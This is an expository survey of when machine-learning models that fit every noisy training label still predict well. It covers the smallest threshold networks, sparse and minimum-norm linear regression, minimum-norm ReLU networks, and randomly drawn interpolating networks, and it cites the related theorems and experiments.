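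The lower-order terms are a bigger obstacle. For the 10,000 images, the construction uses 1,024 blocks. The flips in each block carry fewer than five bits of information, but the block's string has 62 bits, so the strings take about 63,000 bits to store 4,690 bits of information. Computing the codes takes another 17 million weights, because a threshold network needs 786 units to compute the parity of up to 784 bits.

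Longer inputs allow larger samples, but the terms shrink slowly relative to mH(L*). One step in finding the right block takes up to about (mH(L*))^(3/4) · (2 log m)^4 weights, times a constant. If that constant is 1 and noise is 10%, this is about 30,000 times mH(L*) for a sample of 10^14, and it falls below mH(L*) only when m reaches about 10^39. So for d = 100, the theorem gives no useful number for any permitted sample size. These weight counts come from the construction, and the true smallest network may be far smaller. Harel and colleagues describe logarithmic terms in their convergence rate as artifacts of the analysis.

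However, some of the dependence on d is unavoidable. Suppose the d + 1 inputs that consist of some number of 0s followed by 1s have alternating labels. Moving along this series changes one bit at a time from 1 to 0. A unit in the first layer can change its output at most once along the series, because all its weights have the same sign. The label changes d times, so the first layer needs at least d units with d weights each. For images of 784 bits, that is more than 600,000 weights to fit only 785 examples. If the first layer may also use weights of −1, the requirement on m drops from d² log d to d^(3/2) log d.

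Harel and colleagues concede that 16 layers and widths that grow faster than m^(3/4), where m is the number of examples, may be impractical for real data sets. For a million examples, m^(3/4) is about 32,000 units.

### Weights with more than two values

Most neural networks have weights with many possible values. Suppose each weight can take Q values, including 0 and 1. The construction is still available, so the smallest interpolator has at most about mH(L*) weights. But each of these can now hold log Q bits of information, and the length that enters the lemma rises to mH(L*) · log Q. The bound for arbitrary noise becomes

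1 − Q^(−H(L*)).

It is below one half only when H(L*) is less than 1/log Q. The table shows how quickly it weakens.

| Values per weight, Q | Bits per weight | Noise level at which the bound reaches 0.5 | Bound at 1% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.054 |
| 4 | 2 | 11% | 0.106 |
| 16 | 4 | 4.2% | 0.201 |
| 256 | 8 | 1.7% | 0.361 |
| 65,536 | 16 | 0.7% | 0.592 |

Practitioners often compress trained networks to 8 or 4 bits per weight. At 8 bits, the theorem gives no useful guarantee at 2% noise.

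The bound is weaker because the construction uses only two of the Q values each weight can take, so it doesn't show that networks with finer weights predict worse. A network that stored log Q bits of information about the flipped labels in each weight would need only mH(L*)/log Q weights, and the original bound would hold again. Harel and colleagues leave finding such a construction to future work. Without one, we can't rule out that the spare capacity makes the smallest network's predictions worse.

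The result also extends to networks of ReLU units, which output their total when it is positive and 0 otherwise. A slightly larger ReLU network with a fixed number of weight values can imitate any threshold network. But the guarantee is again weaker, for the same reason.

### Earlier results on circuits and memorisation

A threshold network is a kind of circuit, and circuit size has been studied since the 1940s. Describing a circuit with s simple gates takes about s log s bits, because the description must list each gate's inputs. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that most functions of d input bits need about 2^d/d gates, since specifying such a function takes 2^d bits, one for each possible input. In 1958, Oleg Lupanov proved that this many AND, OR and NOT gates are enough for every function, with a leading constant of 1. For 20 input bits, 2^d/d is about 52,000 gates.

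Lupanov's circuits compute a function on all its inputs, whereas an interpolator only has to be right on m of them. Alexander Chashkin dealt with this case in 2006. If k of the m specified answers are 1, a circuit needs only about

log C(m, k) / log log C(m, k)

gates, plus a term proportional to d. For 1,000 flips among 10,000 images, the main term is about 385 gates. Describing that many gates takes roughly mH(k/m) bits for large samples, so the smallest circuit of this kind that fits noisy labels should have the same limiting errors as the smallest threshold network. Chashkin's circuits can be arbitrarily deep, however. Harel and colleagues knew of no comparable result for threshold networks of fixed depth. They think that it might be possible to adapt Chashkin's method, but their own proof takes a different route.

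Research on memorisation studies how few units or parameters a network needs to fit any m labels. Networks of depth about √m can do this with about √m parameters, which would be around 100 for the 10,000 images. But recording the flips takes 4,690 bits, so these parameters would have to hold at least 47 bits each on average. In the known constructions with fewer than m parameters, the number of bits per example grows without limit as m increases, so the lemmas give no guarantee.

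*Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) constructs a network that stores the labels for a block of examples in the binary digits of one number and extracts the digits it needs. A second number holds the positions of the same examples. The network therefore uses bits to describe the inputs, as an exception list does, while the flip-storing network avoids this by hashing the inputs.

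### Looped networks and finer weights

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) suggests one way around the limit on weight values. It studies transformers (the type of network behind current language models) that apply the same layers repeatedly, with the network itself determining when to stop. Each weight is a multiple of some fixed step, up to a fixed maximum. The size of the network is its weight norm, which is the number of nonzero weights when every weight is 0 or plus or minus one step.

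If the shortest program for a function has K bits, the smallest norm of a looped network that computes it is close to K/log K for large K, again with a leading constant of 1. Each nonzero weight stores about log K bits, almost all of them in its position among the many zero weights, so the number of values a weight can take makes no difference in the limit.

Musat doesn't analyse noisy labels. The paper's bound for networks that fit every training label is essentially their description length divided by m, which is useless above 11% noise. Combining the equivalence with the lemmas of Manoj and Srebro should give a stronger result. The equivalence implies that the interpolating network with the smallest norm has a description at most slightly longer than the shortest interpolating program, and the relative difference vanishes as the sample grows. The network's limiting error under random label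 noise would then also be 2L*(1 − L*), for any fixed number of weight values. But it may be very slow to run, because looped networks can run as long as any program, and the smallest one could carry out the same hopeless search.

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) allow ReLU networks of any depth, with real-valued weights instead of weights from a fixed set. They also allow an adversary to alter the labels. Their guarantee covers a network drawn at random from all those that fit the data, but not the smallest one.

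## The fewest real-valued parameters

In the threshold networks that Harel and colleagues studied, every weight is 0 or 1, so counting weights is nearly the same as counting bits. This isn't true of real-valued parameters, because one real number has infinitely many digits and can hold any amount of information. A learner that returns the interpolator with the fewest real-valued parameters may therefore store all the noise in one of them.

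### One parameter that fits any labels

Consider predictors that read a single number x and output 1 if sin(θx) is negative and 0 otherwise. The positive number θ is the only parameter. Take the m inputs 1, 2, 4, and so on up to 2^(m−1), and give them any labels y₁, …, y_m. To find a θ that fits, we write the labels as binary digits after the point, add a final 1, and multiply by a full turn:

θ = 2π × 0.y₁y₂…y_m1.

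Doubling a binary number shifts its digits one place to the left, and whole turns don't affect the sine, so the angle at the i-th input is 0.yᵢ…y_m1 of a turn. If yᵢ is 1, the angle is between a half and a whole turn, where the sine is negative and the predictor outputs 1. If yᵢ is 0, the angle is less than half a turn and the predictor outputs 0. For example, for the labels 1, 0, 1, θ is 2π × 0.6875. At the inputs 1, 2 and 4, the angles are 0.6875, 0.375 and 0.75 of a turn, so the outputs are 1, 0, 1.

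A set of predictors shatters a set of inputs if it contains a predictor for every possible labeling of those inputs. Its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. Rules of the form "output 1 if x is at least t" have one parameter and a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold can give 1 to the smaller of two inputs and 0 to the larger. The sine family also has one parameter, but it shatters sets of every size, so its VC dimension is infinite. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the central theorem about VC dimension, from 1971. A set of predictors has finite VC dimension if and only if, with enough data, training error is close to true error for all its predictors at once, whatever the source of the data.

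Powers of two are convenient for the proof, but the sine family can fit other inputs too. If the inputs come from a continuous distribution, a 19th-century theorem by Leopold Kronecker implies that, with probability 1, any labels we give them can be fit by some θ. The number of parameters therefore doesn't limit what the learner can fit, and it doesn't help the learner choose among the fits either. If we add new inputs and make up labels for them, some θ fits both the training labels and the made-up ones, and this fit still has only one parameter.

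No rule for breaking these ties would help when labels are noisy. Suppose 100 inputs lie between 0 and 1 and 10 of their labels are wrong. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose which 10. As θ rises from 0 to T, the prediction at each input changes at most T/π times, so these waves produce at most 1 + 100T/π different sets of labels. So for at least half of the choices, a wave that fits must change sign more than 80 billion times between 0 and 1. Such a fast wave is negative on about half of any short interval, so it gets about half of all new inputs wrong. As the sample grows, the error of every sine wave that fits tends to 0.5, which makes the overfitting catastrophic.

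Counting bits measures a model's size more accurately than counting parameters. To produce all 2^m possible sets of labels, θ needs about m bits, one per example. At that length, Manoj and Srebro's bound allows an error of 0.5.

### Networks with few but very precise weights

The sine function is an extreme case. The number of parameters in a ReLU network does limit what it can fit, even if the weights have unlimited precision. A ReLU network with W parameters has a VC dimension at most proportional to W², so fitting every labeling of m inputs requires at least about √m parameters. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that about √m are also enough, up to logarithmic factors, for any m inputs that are not too close together.

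Their network is only 12 units wide and about √m layers deep. It first projects the inputs onto a line and stretches the line until neighbouring inputs are at least 2 apart. It then cuts the line into roughly √m pieces, each with roughly √m inputs, and stores the positions and labels for each piece in the digits of two very long whole numbers. Given an input, the network reads the positions stored for that input's piece until one matches, then outputs the corresponding label. To read the digits, it repeatedly applies a triangle-shaped function. Each application doubles the number of peaks, much as doubling x doubles the angle in the sine example.

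For the 10,000 images of 784 bits, the formulas give about 365 pieces with 27 images each. Each position takes about 40 bits, so the number that lists the positions in one piece has about 1,100 bits. Weights in trained networks usually have 16 or 32 bits. Altogether the network stores about 41 bits per image, which is far too many for a guarantee based on length.

Vardi and colleagues also proved that such precision is unavoidable. If each of W weights has B bits, listing every weight's value and the two units it connects describes the network in about WB + W log W bits. Fitting every binary labeling of m inputs takes 2^m different predictors, so the description must have at least m bits. For a million inputs, 1,000 weights therefore need on the order of 1,000 bits each, and 10,000 weights need on the order of 100 bits each. For every precision up to about √m bits, there are networks that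 meet this limit up to logarithmic factors.

So the total number of bits stays at about m or more, however few weights the network has. This is also why the guarantee for the smallest threshold network became weaker with each additional bit per weight. Later constructions still depend on precise weights. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) studies networks that must keep each stored label when the input changes slightly. One of its constructions uses the network of Vardi and colleagues as a component and again needs weights of up to about √m bits each.

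### The sparsest linear fit

In linear regression, the labels are real numbers and the predictor is a weighted sum of features. Suppose we want to predict blood pressure from the activity of 20,000 genes, measured in 400 patients. Assume each patient's blood pressure is the sum of w*ⱼxⱼ over all genes, where xⱼ is the activity of gene j, plus random noise with variance σ². Only a few of the true coefficients w*ⱼ are nonzero. Because there are more genes than patients, many choices of coefficients fit the data exactly.

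We score predictions by their expected squared error, which is at least σ² for any predictor. The excess error is the amount above σ². Overfitting is benign if the excess error tends to zero as the sample grows, tempered if it tends to a positive number, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. A tempered interpolator can still predict worse than a model that ignores the genes by setting every coefficient to zero. If the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the excess error is the sum of the squared differences between the learned and true coefficients, so the excess error of the model that ignores the genes is the sum of the squared true coefficients.

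The smallest linear model is the one with the fewest nonzero coefficients. With continuous noise, fitting m labels exactly almost always takes at least m features, and almost any m features will do. In the example, about 10^850 interpolators therefore tie for smallest, each with 400 nonzero coefficients. If we chose the 400 features at random, the overfitting would typically be catastrophic, with excess error proportional to m.

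The usual way to choose is basis pursuit, which minimises the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients). It is fast and uses at most m features. When the labels contain no noise and few enough of the true coefficients are nonzero, it finds the true coefficients exactly.

Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, showed what noise does to such sparse fits. They considered the case where all true coefficients are zero, so that the labels are pure noise and their squares add up to about mσ². To reproduce these labels, the learned coefficients must be large enough, and how large depends on how strongly the chosen features can amplify them. For Gaussian features, the squares of the fitted labels are in total at most about 4m(1 + √ln(d/m))² times those of the coefficients, whichever m of the d features we choose. The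 excess error of any interpolator with m nonzero coefficients is therefore at least about

σ² / (4(1 + √ln(d/m))²),

which shrinks only like 1/ln(d/m). If the interpolator may use all d features, the amplification can be about d, and the smallest possible excess error is about σ²m/d.

Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021), in *Tight bounds for minimum l1-norm interpolation of noisy data*, proved that with d features and m patients, the excess error of basis pursuit is σ²/ln(d/m), up to a correction that becomes negligible when d is much larger than m. The theorem requires independent Gaussian features, Gaussian noise and a sparse truth, and d must grow somewhat faster than m but more slowly than exponentially in m^(1/5). Under these conditions the excess error tends to zero, so overfitting is benign, which disproved an earlier conjecture. This happens only because d grows faster than m. If d stays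 at 50 times m, no interpolator's excess error tends to zero.

Convergence is also very slow. With 400 patients and 20,000 genes, the excess error is about 0.26σ². Halving it would take a million genes, and reducing it to 0.1σ² would take nearly nine million. The Lasso, which also penalises the L1 norm but leaves some error on the training labels, has an excess error of order σ² ln(d)/m when one gene matters. Ignoring constants, this is 0.025σ², about a tenth of basis pursuit's.

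### Spreading the noise over many features

We can also choose the interpolator with the smallest L2 norm (the smallest sum of squared coefficients). It generally uses every feature, so it has as many parameters as possible. Muthukumar and colleagues explain its behaviour using an example where the features are waves of different frequencies, measured at evenly spaced points. If there are 50 times as many waves as points, the waves fall into groups of 50, and all the waves in a group have the same values at those points. Suppose the coefficients in one group must sum to c to fit the noise. A sparse interpolator puts all of c on one wave, which adds c² to the excess error. The minimum-L2 interpolator puts c/50 on each wave, which adds only 50 × (c/50)² = c²/50.

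Unfortunately, the same thing happens to the signal. If one wave in the group has a true coefficient of 1, the minimum-L2 interpolator gives it only 0.02 and spreads the rest over the other 49. Muthukumar and colleagues call this "bleeding".

The table compares the two interpolators in the example with 400 patients and 20,000 genes, where only one gene matters and its coefficient is 1. The values are excess errors calculated from the formulas for independent Gaussian features.

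| Predictor | σ² = 0.1 | σ² = 1 | σ² = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the genes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum L2 norm | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Minimum L1 norm | 0.03 | 0.26 | 1.28 |
| Best possible interpolator | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

In simulations with these dimensions, Wang and colleagues found the same pattern. The L1 method's error followed σ²/ln(d/m), while the L2 method's error hardly changed with the noise. With enough noise, the sparse interpolator predicts worse than a model that ignores the genes.

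The L2 method does much better if the features that matter vary more than the others. A feature that varies a lot needs only a small coefficient to have a given effect, so the method uses it more. In the example with waves, if the true wave has 1,000 times the variance of each of the other 49, it keeps 95% of its coefficient. It also keeps most of the noise in its group, but this does little harm if only a few groups contain such a wave.

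Chatterji and Long (2021), in *Foolish Crowds Support Benign Overfitting*, compared the two methods in this more favourable setting. A few strong features have variance 1, all others have a small variance ε, and only the strong features affect the label. The noise must be at least a fixed fraction of the signal. They proved that any interpolator with at most s nonzero coefficients, where s is at least m, has an excess error of at least a constant times

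σ²m / (s · ln²(3d/s)).

For basis pursuit, s equals m and the lower bound on excess error is σ²/ln²(3d/m). With five strong features, m² features in total, ε = 1/m² and σ² = 1, the L2 method's excess error is at most of order 1/m. For 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, the L2 method's excess error is at most 0.0001 and basis pursuit's is at least 0.009. If the noise variance grows like ln² m, the L2 method's excess error still tends to zero, but basis pursuit's does not.

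The bound falls almost in proportion to the number of features the interpolator may use. Chatterji and Long compare this to the wisdom of crowds, where averaging many opinions cancels individual errors. Here the interpolator spreads the noise over a "foolish crowd" of weak features, each with a tiny effect on predictions. Peter Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler described which patterns of variances make this possible in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019). Roughly, the total variance must not be too large, and beyond a few strong features there must be very many weak ones with similar variances.

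Muthukumar and colleagues combined sparsity and spreading in an interpolator that first recovers the signal with a sparse method, then fits the remaining noise with small coefficients on many features. When the true signal is sparse, the interpolator's excess error shrinks at the fastest rate any interpolator can achieve. It is far from the smallest model that fits the data, but like the program with an exception list, it stores the noise where it rarely matters for prediction.

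### Small weights instead of few weights

Practical neural networks often have far more parameters than they need to fit the data, and training tends to keep their weights small without reducing their number. This suggests that a network's size can also be measured by its weight norm, here the sum of the squares of the weights. The learner may use any number of units and returns the interpolating network with the smallest norm.

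In *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2023), Joshi, Vardi and Srebro analysed this rule for networks with one input and one hidden layer. The inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and each label is the value of a smooth enough function plus noise. The smallest-norm network is a curve made of straight pieces that passes through all the data points. Bends in the curve increase the norm, and extending the lines from both sides of a gap until they meet can save a bend. The smallest-norm curve therefore sometimes has a spike above or below the data. Joining neighbouring points by straight lines would make overfitting tempered, because each prediction would lie between two noisy labels.

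The spike is high if the gap is much wider than the gaps on either side. If both neighbouring gaps are a tenth as wide and the labels at their ends differ by 1, the two lines can meet about five units beyond the data. For randomly placed inputs, the probability that both neighbouring gaps are smaller than a fraction t of their usual size is proportional to t². The probability that a spike exceeds a large height h is therefore proportional to 1/h². Such spikes have a finite average height but an infinite average squared height.

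Whether overfitting is tempered or catastrophic therefore depends on how we measure error. With absolute error, overfitting is tempered, and with high probability the network's error is at most a constant times that of the true function. Squared error grows without limit as the sample grows, so by that measure overfitting is catastrophic. Even the absolute error has an infinite average over training samples, because the first two inputs are occasionally so close together that the line through them is extremely steep at the edge. Mallinar and colleagues classify methods by this average, using definitions that Joshi and colleagues argue need refining. If the inputs are evenly spaced, a spike can at most double the height, and overfitting is tempered for both kinds of error.

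In classification the height of a spike hardly matters, because only the sign of the output counts. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir, 2023) studies networks with one hidden layer when the correct label is +1 for every input and a share p of the training labels are flipped to −1. Once such a network fits the data, gradient descent on a standard loss leads towards solutions that satisfy necessary conditions for a minimal norm. When each input is a single number, overfitting is tempered. Any such solution has an error against clean labels between a constant times p⁵ and a constant times √p, and the error is proportional to p for solutions whose norm no small change can reduce. In the latter solutions, the output around an isolated wrong label falls to −1 and returns to +1 along straight lines, so it is negative on a sizeable part of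 the gap between the neighbouring training points.

Overfitting can become benign when the inputs have many dimensions. If the number of dimensions is larger than about m², random inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, and a unit that responds to one training example barely responds to the others. Fitting every +1 label separately would take a norm proportional to the number of correct labels. The norm is smaller if the network uses bias terms, constants added inside the units, to make the output positive everywhere and then corrects only the flipped examples. It is then proportional to the number of flipped labels, which falls with the noise. The smallest-norm network is therefore a default answer with a list of exceptions. In a programming language, this kind of solution takes too many bits to be the shortest program.

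The benign result depends on the bias terms, because without them a network with two hidden units that fits even one flipped label gets at least half of all inputs wrong. The result is also modest, because a predictor that always answers +1 is already perfect on this task. Kornowski and colleagues leave open whether it extends to cases where the correct label depends on the input. In their experiments with 500 and 2,000 examples, the behaviour changed gradually from tempered to benign as the dimension rose, and networks with 50 and 3,000 units behaved almost identically. With close to half of the labels flipped, the error stayed well above zero even in the highest dimension they tried.

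*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* shows that, for a fixed number of dimensions, a broad class of smallest-norm rules can't be benign. A Sobolev norm measures the size of a function and its derivatives up to some order k, so a function with a small norm is smooth. For a certain range of k, the theorem covers every interpolator whose norm is within a constant factor γ of the smallest possible. It assumes that the true function is smooth, that noise affects the labels everywhere and that the inputs are spread fairly evenly over a bounded region. With high probability, the excess error then stays above a positive constant no matter how large the sample is.

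The proof first constructs an interpolator from separate bumps, one around each data point. The norm of this function is an upper bound on the smallest norm. With m data points in d dimensions, many noisy points lie about m^(−1/d) from their nearest neighbor. A function that fits one of these points and has a norm within the bound can't return to the correct value immediately, so it is wrong in a region around the point with volume proportional to 1/m. Since a constant fraction of the points have such a region, the total volume where the function is wrong doesn't shrink as m grows.

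A function with much narrower bumps could fit the same noise and add less error, but its derivatives, and therefore its norm, would be much larger. Accordingly, the theorem's lower bound falls as γ increases. In three dimensions, with a norm based on the squares of the first two derivatives, allowing twice the norm lowers the bound by a factor of 64. Since the theorem gives only a lower bound on the error, it doesn't establish whether overfitting is tempered or catastrophic.

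## Networks drawn at random or trained by gradient descent

In practice, training a neural network starts from random weights and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples. This procedure does not search for the smallest network that fits the data, or explicitly favour small networks at all, but the result may still behave like the smallest interpolator.

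*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) uses a cruder learner, called guess and check, which helps separate the effect of the network's structure from the effect of gradient descent. It sets all the weights at random, checks whether the network fits every training label, and starts again if it doesn't. The result is a uniform draw from all the weight settings that fit the data.

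### Luck measured in bits

Guess and check goes through an endless list of random networks, drawn before seeing any data, and returns the first one that fits. If a random network fits the sample with probability p, the first fit comes after about 1/p draws, and writing down its position takes about −log p bits. If one network in a billion fits, the position takes about 30 bits. The position works like the seed in the shortest-program construction, and the proofs use −log p in place of description length.

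Under random label noise, this length also averages at least the entropy of the noise, mH(L*) bits. For given inputs, each network produces exactly one set of labels, so the probabilities of fitting each possible set add up to 1. This makes −log p a valid code length for the labels, so its average can't be less than their entropy.

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, studied clean labels. They assume that some small network, the teacher, gives every label correctly. Let p* be the probability that a random setting of the large network computes the same function as the teacher. A random interpolator then has a true error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ as soon as

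m ≥ (ln(1/p*) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

The learner rarely has to test many more than the first 1/p* networks on the list, so it in effect chooses from a finite set fixed in advance, and the counting argument for clean labels applies. The number of networks it tests depends on the sample, but a rough estimate is enough because doubling the number adds only one bit. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that an Occam rule, which returns the interpolator with the largest prior weight, needs about the same number of examples.

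### A small network inside a large one

The guarantee is useful only if p* is not too small. In a network with a million weights, any particular setting of the weights has a tiny probability. But if a small network can compute a function, a large one can compute it with very many settings of its weights.

For example, a teacher network might have 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units each and one output, while the large network has the same depth but 1,000 units in each hidden layer. Every parameter takes one of 16 values, including 0, and each unit multiplies its weighted sum by its own multiplier before adding a bias. The large network can copy the teacher by using the teacher's weights in 20 units of each hidden layer and setting the multiplier and bias of the other 980 to 0. Those 980 units then output 0 for any activation function that maps 0 to 0, so the more than a million weights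 into and out of them can have any value.

In general, −log p* is at most (T + 2U) log Q, where T is the number of weights in the teacher, U the number of units in the large network and Q the number of values per parameter. In the example, this bound is about 25,700 bits, whereas the large network's parameters take 4.4 million bits to write down. About 178,000 examples therefore guarantee an error below 10% with 99% confidence. Allowing for every setting of the large network would raise that number to about 31 million. Bad interpolators still exist, but they quickly become rare as the sample grows. With 200,000 examples, they make up less than 10^(−158) of all interpolators, except in a similarly tiny fraction of samples.

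Without the multipliers, a spare unit is harmless only if all its weights to the copied units are 0, and the bound rises to about 92,000 bits. Buzaglo and colleagues prove similar bounds for convolutional networks, the usual type for images, with channels in place of units.

They also compare random drawing with two explicit preferences for small networks. Choosing the narrowest network that fits gives a better guarantee, which depends only on the teacher's 10,000 bits. Choosing the network with the fewest nonzero weights gives a weaker guarantee than a random draw in some cases, because describing a sparse network also requires the positions of its nonzero weights.

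Buzaglo and colleagues calculated what the formula would require in practice, using the size of ImageNet (about 1.3 million labeled photographs) and the actual errors of two standard networks. ResNet18 gets about 30% of test images wrong. The guarantee would match this if a teacher network an eighth as wide, with about 241,000 parameters, could label every image correctly. For ResNet50, which gets 25% wrong, the teacher would have to be a twentieth as wide, with about 159,000 parameters. Nobody knows whether such teachers exist, and ordinary training might not find them if they did.

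In *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity* (2025), Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy dropped the strong assumption of a perfect teacher. As Madhow and Wang describe it, their learner draws networks from a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a network falls exponentially with its training loss. The error of such a draw is close to that of any good teacher that is small enough for the sample. Structural risk minimisation has a similar guarantee relative to all short predictors at once. But this learner may leave labels unfitted, so the result doesn't cover random networks that have to fit the noise.

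### Random networks that fit noisy labels

No small teacher can fit noisy labels, so the large network must contain a copy of a network bigger than the teacher that does. Harel and colleagues use the interpolating network from their result on smallest networks, which combines the teacher with a second network that stores the flipped labels. The combined network has about mH(L*) one-bit weights, so a random network contains a copy with probability about 2^(−mH(L*)), or somewhat less because the spare units must also be silenced.

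Replacing length with −log p in Manoj and Srebro's two lemmas gives the same limits as for the smallest network: 2L*(1 − L*) under random label noise and at most 1 − 2^(−H(L*)) under arbitrary noise. The learner therefore overfits just as the smallest network does, even though it has no preference for small networks.

The width of the network has to lie within a certain range. Each hidden layer must exceed the teacher's by at least m^(3/4) units times a power of log m, plus a multiple of d log m for inputs of d bits, so that there is room to store the flips. But the bound for arbitrary noise also contains an error term proportional to

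U · log(width + d) / m,

where U is again the number of units in the whole network. Under random label noise, the distance from the limit is at most proportional to the square root of this term. The network must therefore have far fewer units than there are examples. It may have far more weights than examples, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width.

For a million examples and the minimum depth of 16, layers of m^(3/4) units contain about 14 billion weights but only about 474,000 units. Even ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors, the error term is about 7, which is too large to be informative. It falls to 0.1 only at around 10^15 examples. The theorem therefore describes the limit and gives no guarantee for data sets of realistic size.

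The proof also depends on the multipliers. Suppose each layer of a network without them had m^(3/4) working units and as many spare ones. Switching off the spare units would mean fixing about m^1.5 weights between neighbouring layers, which takes more bits than there are labels. Harel and colleagues expect that extending the proof to such networks would require a better estimate of how many weights an interpolator needs.

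A random interpolator has as many weights as its designer chose, and they follow no simple pattern, so it is not a small network. Only its position in the list of random networks takes few bits to write down, but the lemmas require nothing more.

### Continuous weights and corrupted labels

When weights are real numbers, exact copies of a teacher have probability zero, because each copied weight would have to equal one exact value. Madhow and Wang instead let every copied weight vary within a small interval and show that the output barely changes. The volume of all these near-copies replaces p*.

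They study ReLU networks of width W and depth D, with weights drawn uniformly from all the settings that match every training label to within a small tolerance. They count an error when the output for a new input differs from the true function by more than this tolerance, so they measure error against the correct labels. Suppose that a smaller network, of width w and depth d, closely approximates the truth. With clean labels, the error is then at most about

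wdWD / m,

up to constant and logarithmic factors. For a network of width 100 and depth 10, which has about 90,000 weights, and a teacher of width 5 and depth 3, the numerator is 15,000. The learner doesn't need to know w or d. The factor d is there because a small change to an early layer can grow exponentially on its way through the later ones, so the intervals for a deep teacher have to be narrow. Teachers that dampen such changes get a better rate.

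The method also covers some rules that no ReLU network computes exactly, such as one that outputs 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other. For these rules, the error is at most about WD/m.

Next, Madhow and Wang let an adversary see all the inputs and change k of the labels by a bounded amount. The bound becomes roughly

W(wD + k)d / m.

The proof adds a narrow spike to the teacher at each changed example, so that the combined network fits every label but agrees with the teacher almost everywhere else. If k grows sufficiently more slowly than m, the error still tends to zero.

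The guarantee is much weaker when a fixed share η of labels is wrong. The network's depth must then grow in proportion to the number of examples, and the bound is about Wη for a small teacher. At a width of W = 100, the bound is useless once 1% of labels are wrong. It also holds only for a range of sample sizes and eventually grows like log m, for a reason similar to the one that makes exception lists so long. With more examples, the spikes must be narrower to avoid neighbouring inputs, so the weights that place them need more precision, about log m bits for each wrong label. Madhow and Wang call this tempered overfitting, but they have not shown that the error stays below a useful limit as the sample grows. Showing this would require a way to store wrong labels in continuous weights without recording where they are.

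### Experiments with guess and check

Researchers can run guess and check directly only on very small samples. With 10% random label noise, it takes at least 2^(mH(L*)) draws on average, which is about 33,000 for 32 examples and more than 10^14 for 100. So nobody can use this method to test the noisy-label theorem on large samples, and the experiments have used clean labels.

Chiang and colleagues trained LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 parameters, on between 2 and 32 images from two classes of MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They repeatedly drew all the parameters at random between −1 and 1 until the network classified every training image correctly, then tested it on 10,000 other images. These random networks were about as accurate as networks trained by gradient descent, although a network of this size can fit the training images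 and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. Wider random networks were more accurate.

Chiang and colleagues propose that, among the parameter settings that fit the data, those that predict well take up much more space than those that don't, so gradient descent would be likely to find a good one even if it isn't biased toward them. They call this the volume hypothesis.

Chiang and colleagues grouped networks by training loss, which measures how confidently a network fits the labels, after rescaling the weights in each layer. All the networks fitted every label, but those with a lower loss predicted better, and guess and check mostly found networks with a higher loss. They say that without this grouping, gradient descent would have done much better than guess and check. The theorems about random interpolators concern the ungrouped draw, so the experiments don't show that such a draw predicts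 as well as gradient descent.

For larger samples, Chiang and colleagues replaced guess and check with searches that change one weight at a time or try random networks near the best one so far. The networks found this way also predicted about as well as those trained by gradient descent, but these searches don't draw uniformly from the networks that fit. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work does not directly support the volume hypothesis.

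In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney and colleagues attribute the result to how a network's weights determine its function. They reproduced it with a different loss, but not with an architecture they designed to have no bias towards simple functions. This fits Buzaglo and colleagues' explanation that many settings of the weights compute the same simple function.

Other researchers found that gradient descent itself contributes to good prediction. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein compared networks that fit small training samples exactly, some drawn at random and others trained by gradient descent. Greater width helped gradient descent but not random drawing. Greater depth hurt both by similar amounts. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues studied matrix factorisation,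 a simplified setting in which a network multiplies several matrices to recover an unknown one. They proved that random drawing predicts worse as the matrices get wider, so that gradient descent beats it, but predicts better as the number of matrices increases.

The two studies had different results for depth, perhaps because their tasks are so different. Chiang and colleagues reported that width helps random drawing, but neither study found this. The theorems don't settle whether it does, although their bounds get weaker as spare units are added. The good predictions of very wide trained networks therefore probably depend on gradient descent as well as on volume.

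### Label noise in trained networks

In *Distributional Generalization* (2020), Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal relabeled 30% of the dogs in the CIFAR-10 training set as cats and trained a network until it fitted every label. On new images, the network called about 30% of dogs cats, matching the error rate in the training labels, while its errors on the other classes hardly changed.

Two years later, Mallinar and colleagues systematically varied the noise level. They classified networks trained to interpolation as tempered and those stopped early as benign. Harel and colleagues note that the error against clean labels rose roughly linearly with the noise, much as their theorem predicts for random label noise, where the limiting clean error is L*.

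These experiments suggested that fitting the last noisy labels harms prediction, and that it is better to stop training before this happens. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (October 2026) finds that this isn't always so. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained networks on 7,000 images from CIFAR-10: 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 cars each labeled "cat" or "dog" at random. The test set had 2,000 new cats and dogs. The networks had about 1, 10 or 100 parameters per training image, and the results are averages over about 30 runs.

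In a network with fixed random features and in a two-layer network, the test error fell at first and then rose as the network learned the labels of the cars. Larger, deeper networks showed essentially no such rise and made their fewest test errors after they had fitted every random label. With a more typical training procedure, which included randomly cropping and mirroring the images, five architectures with about 2.7 million parameters each all fitted the random labels and kept nearly their best accuracy.

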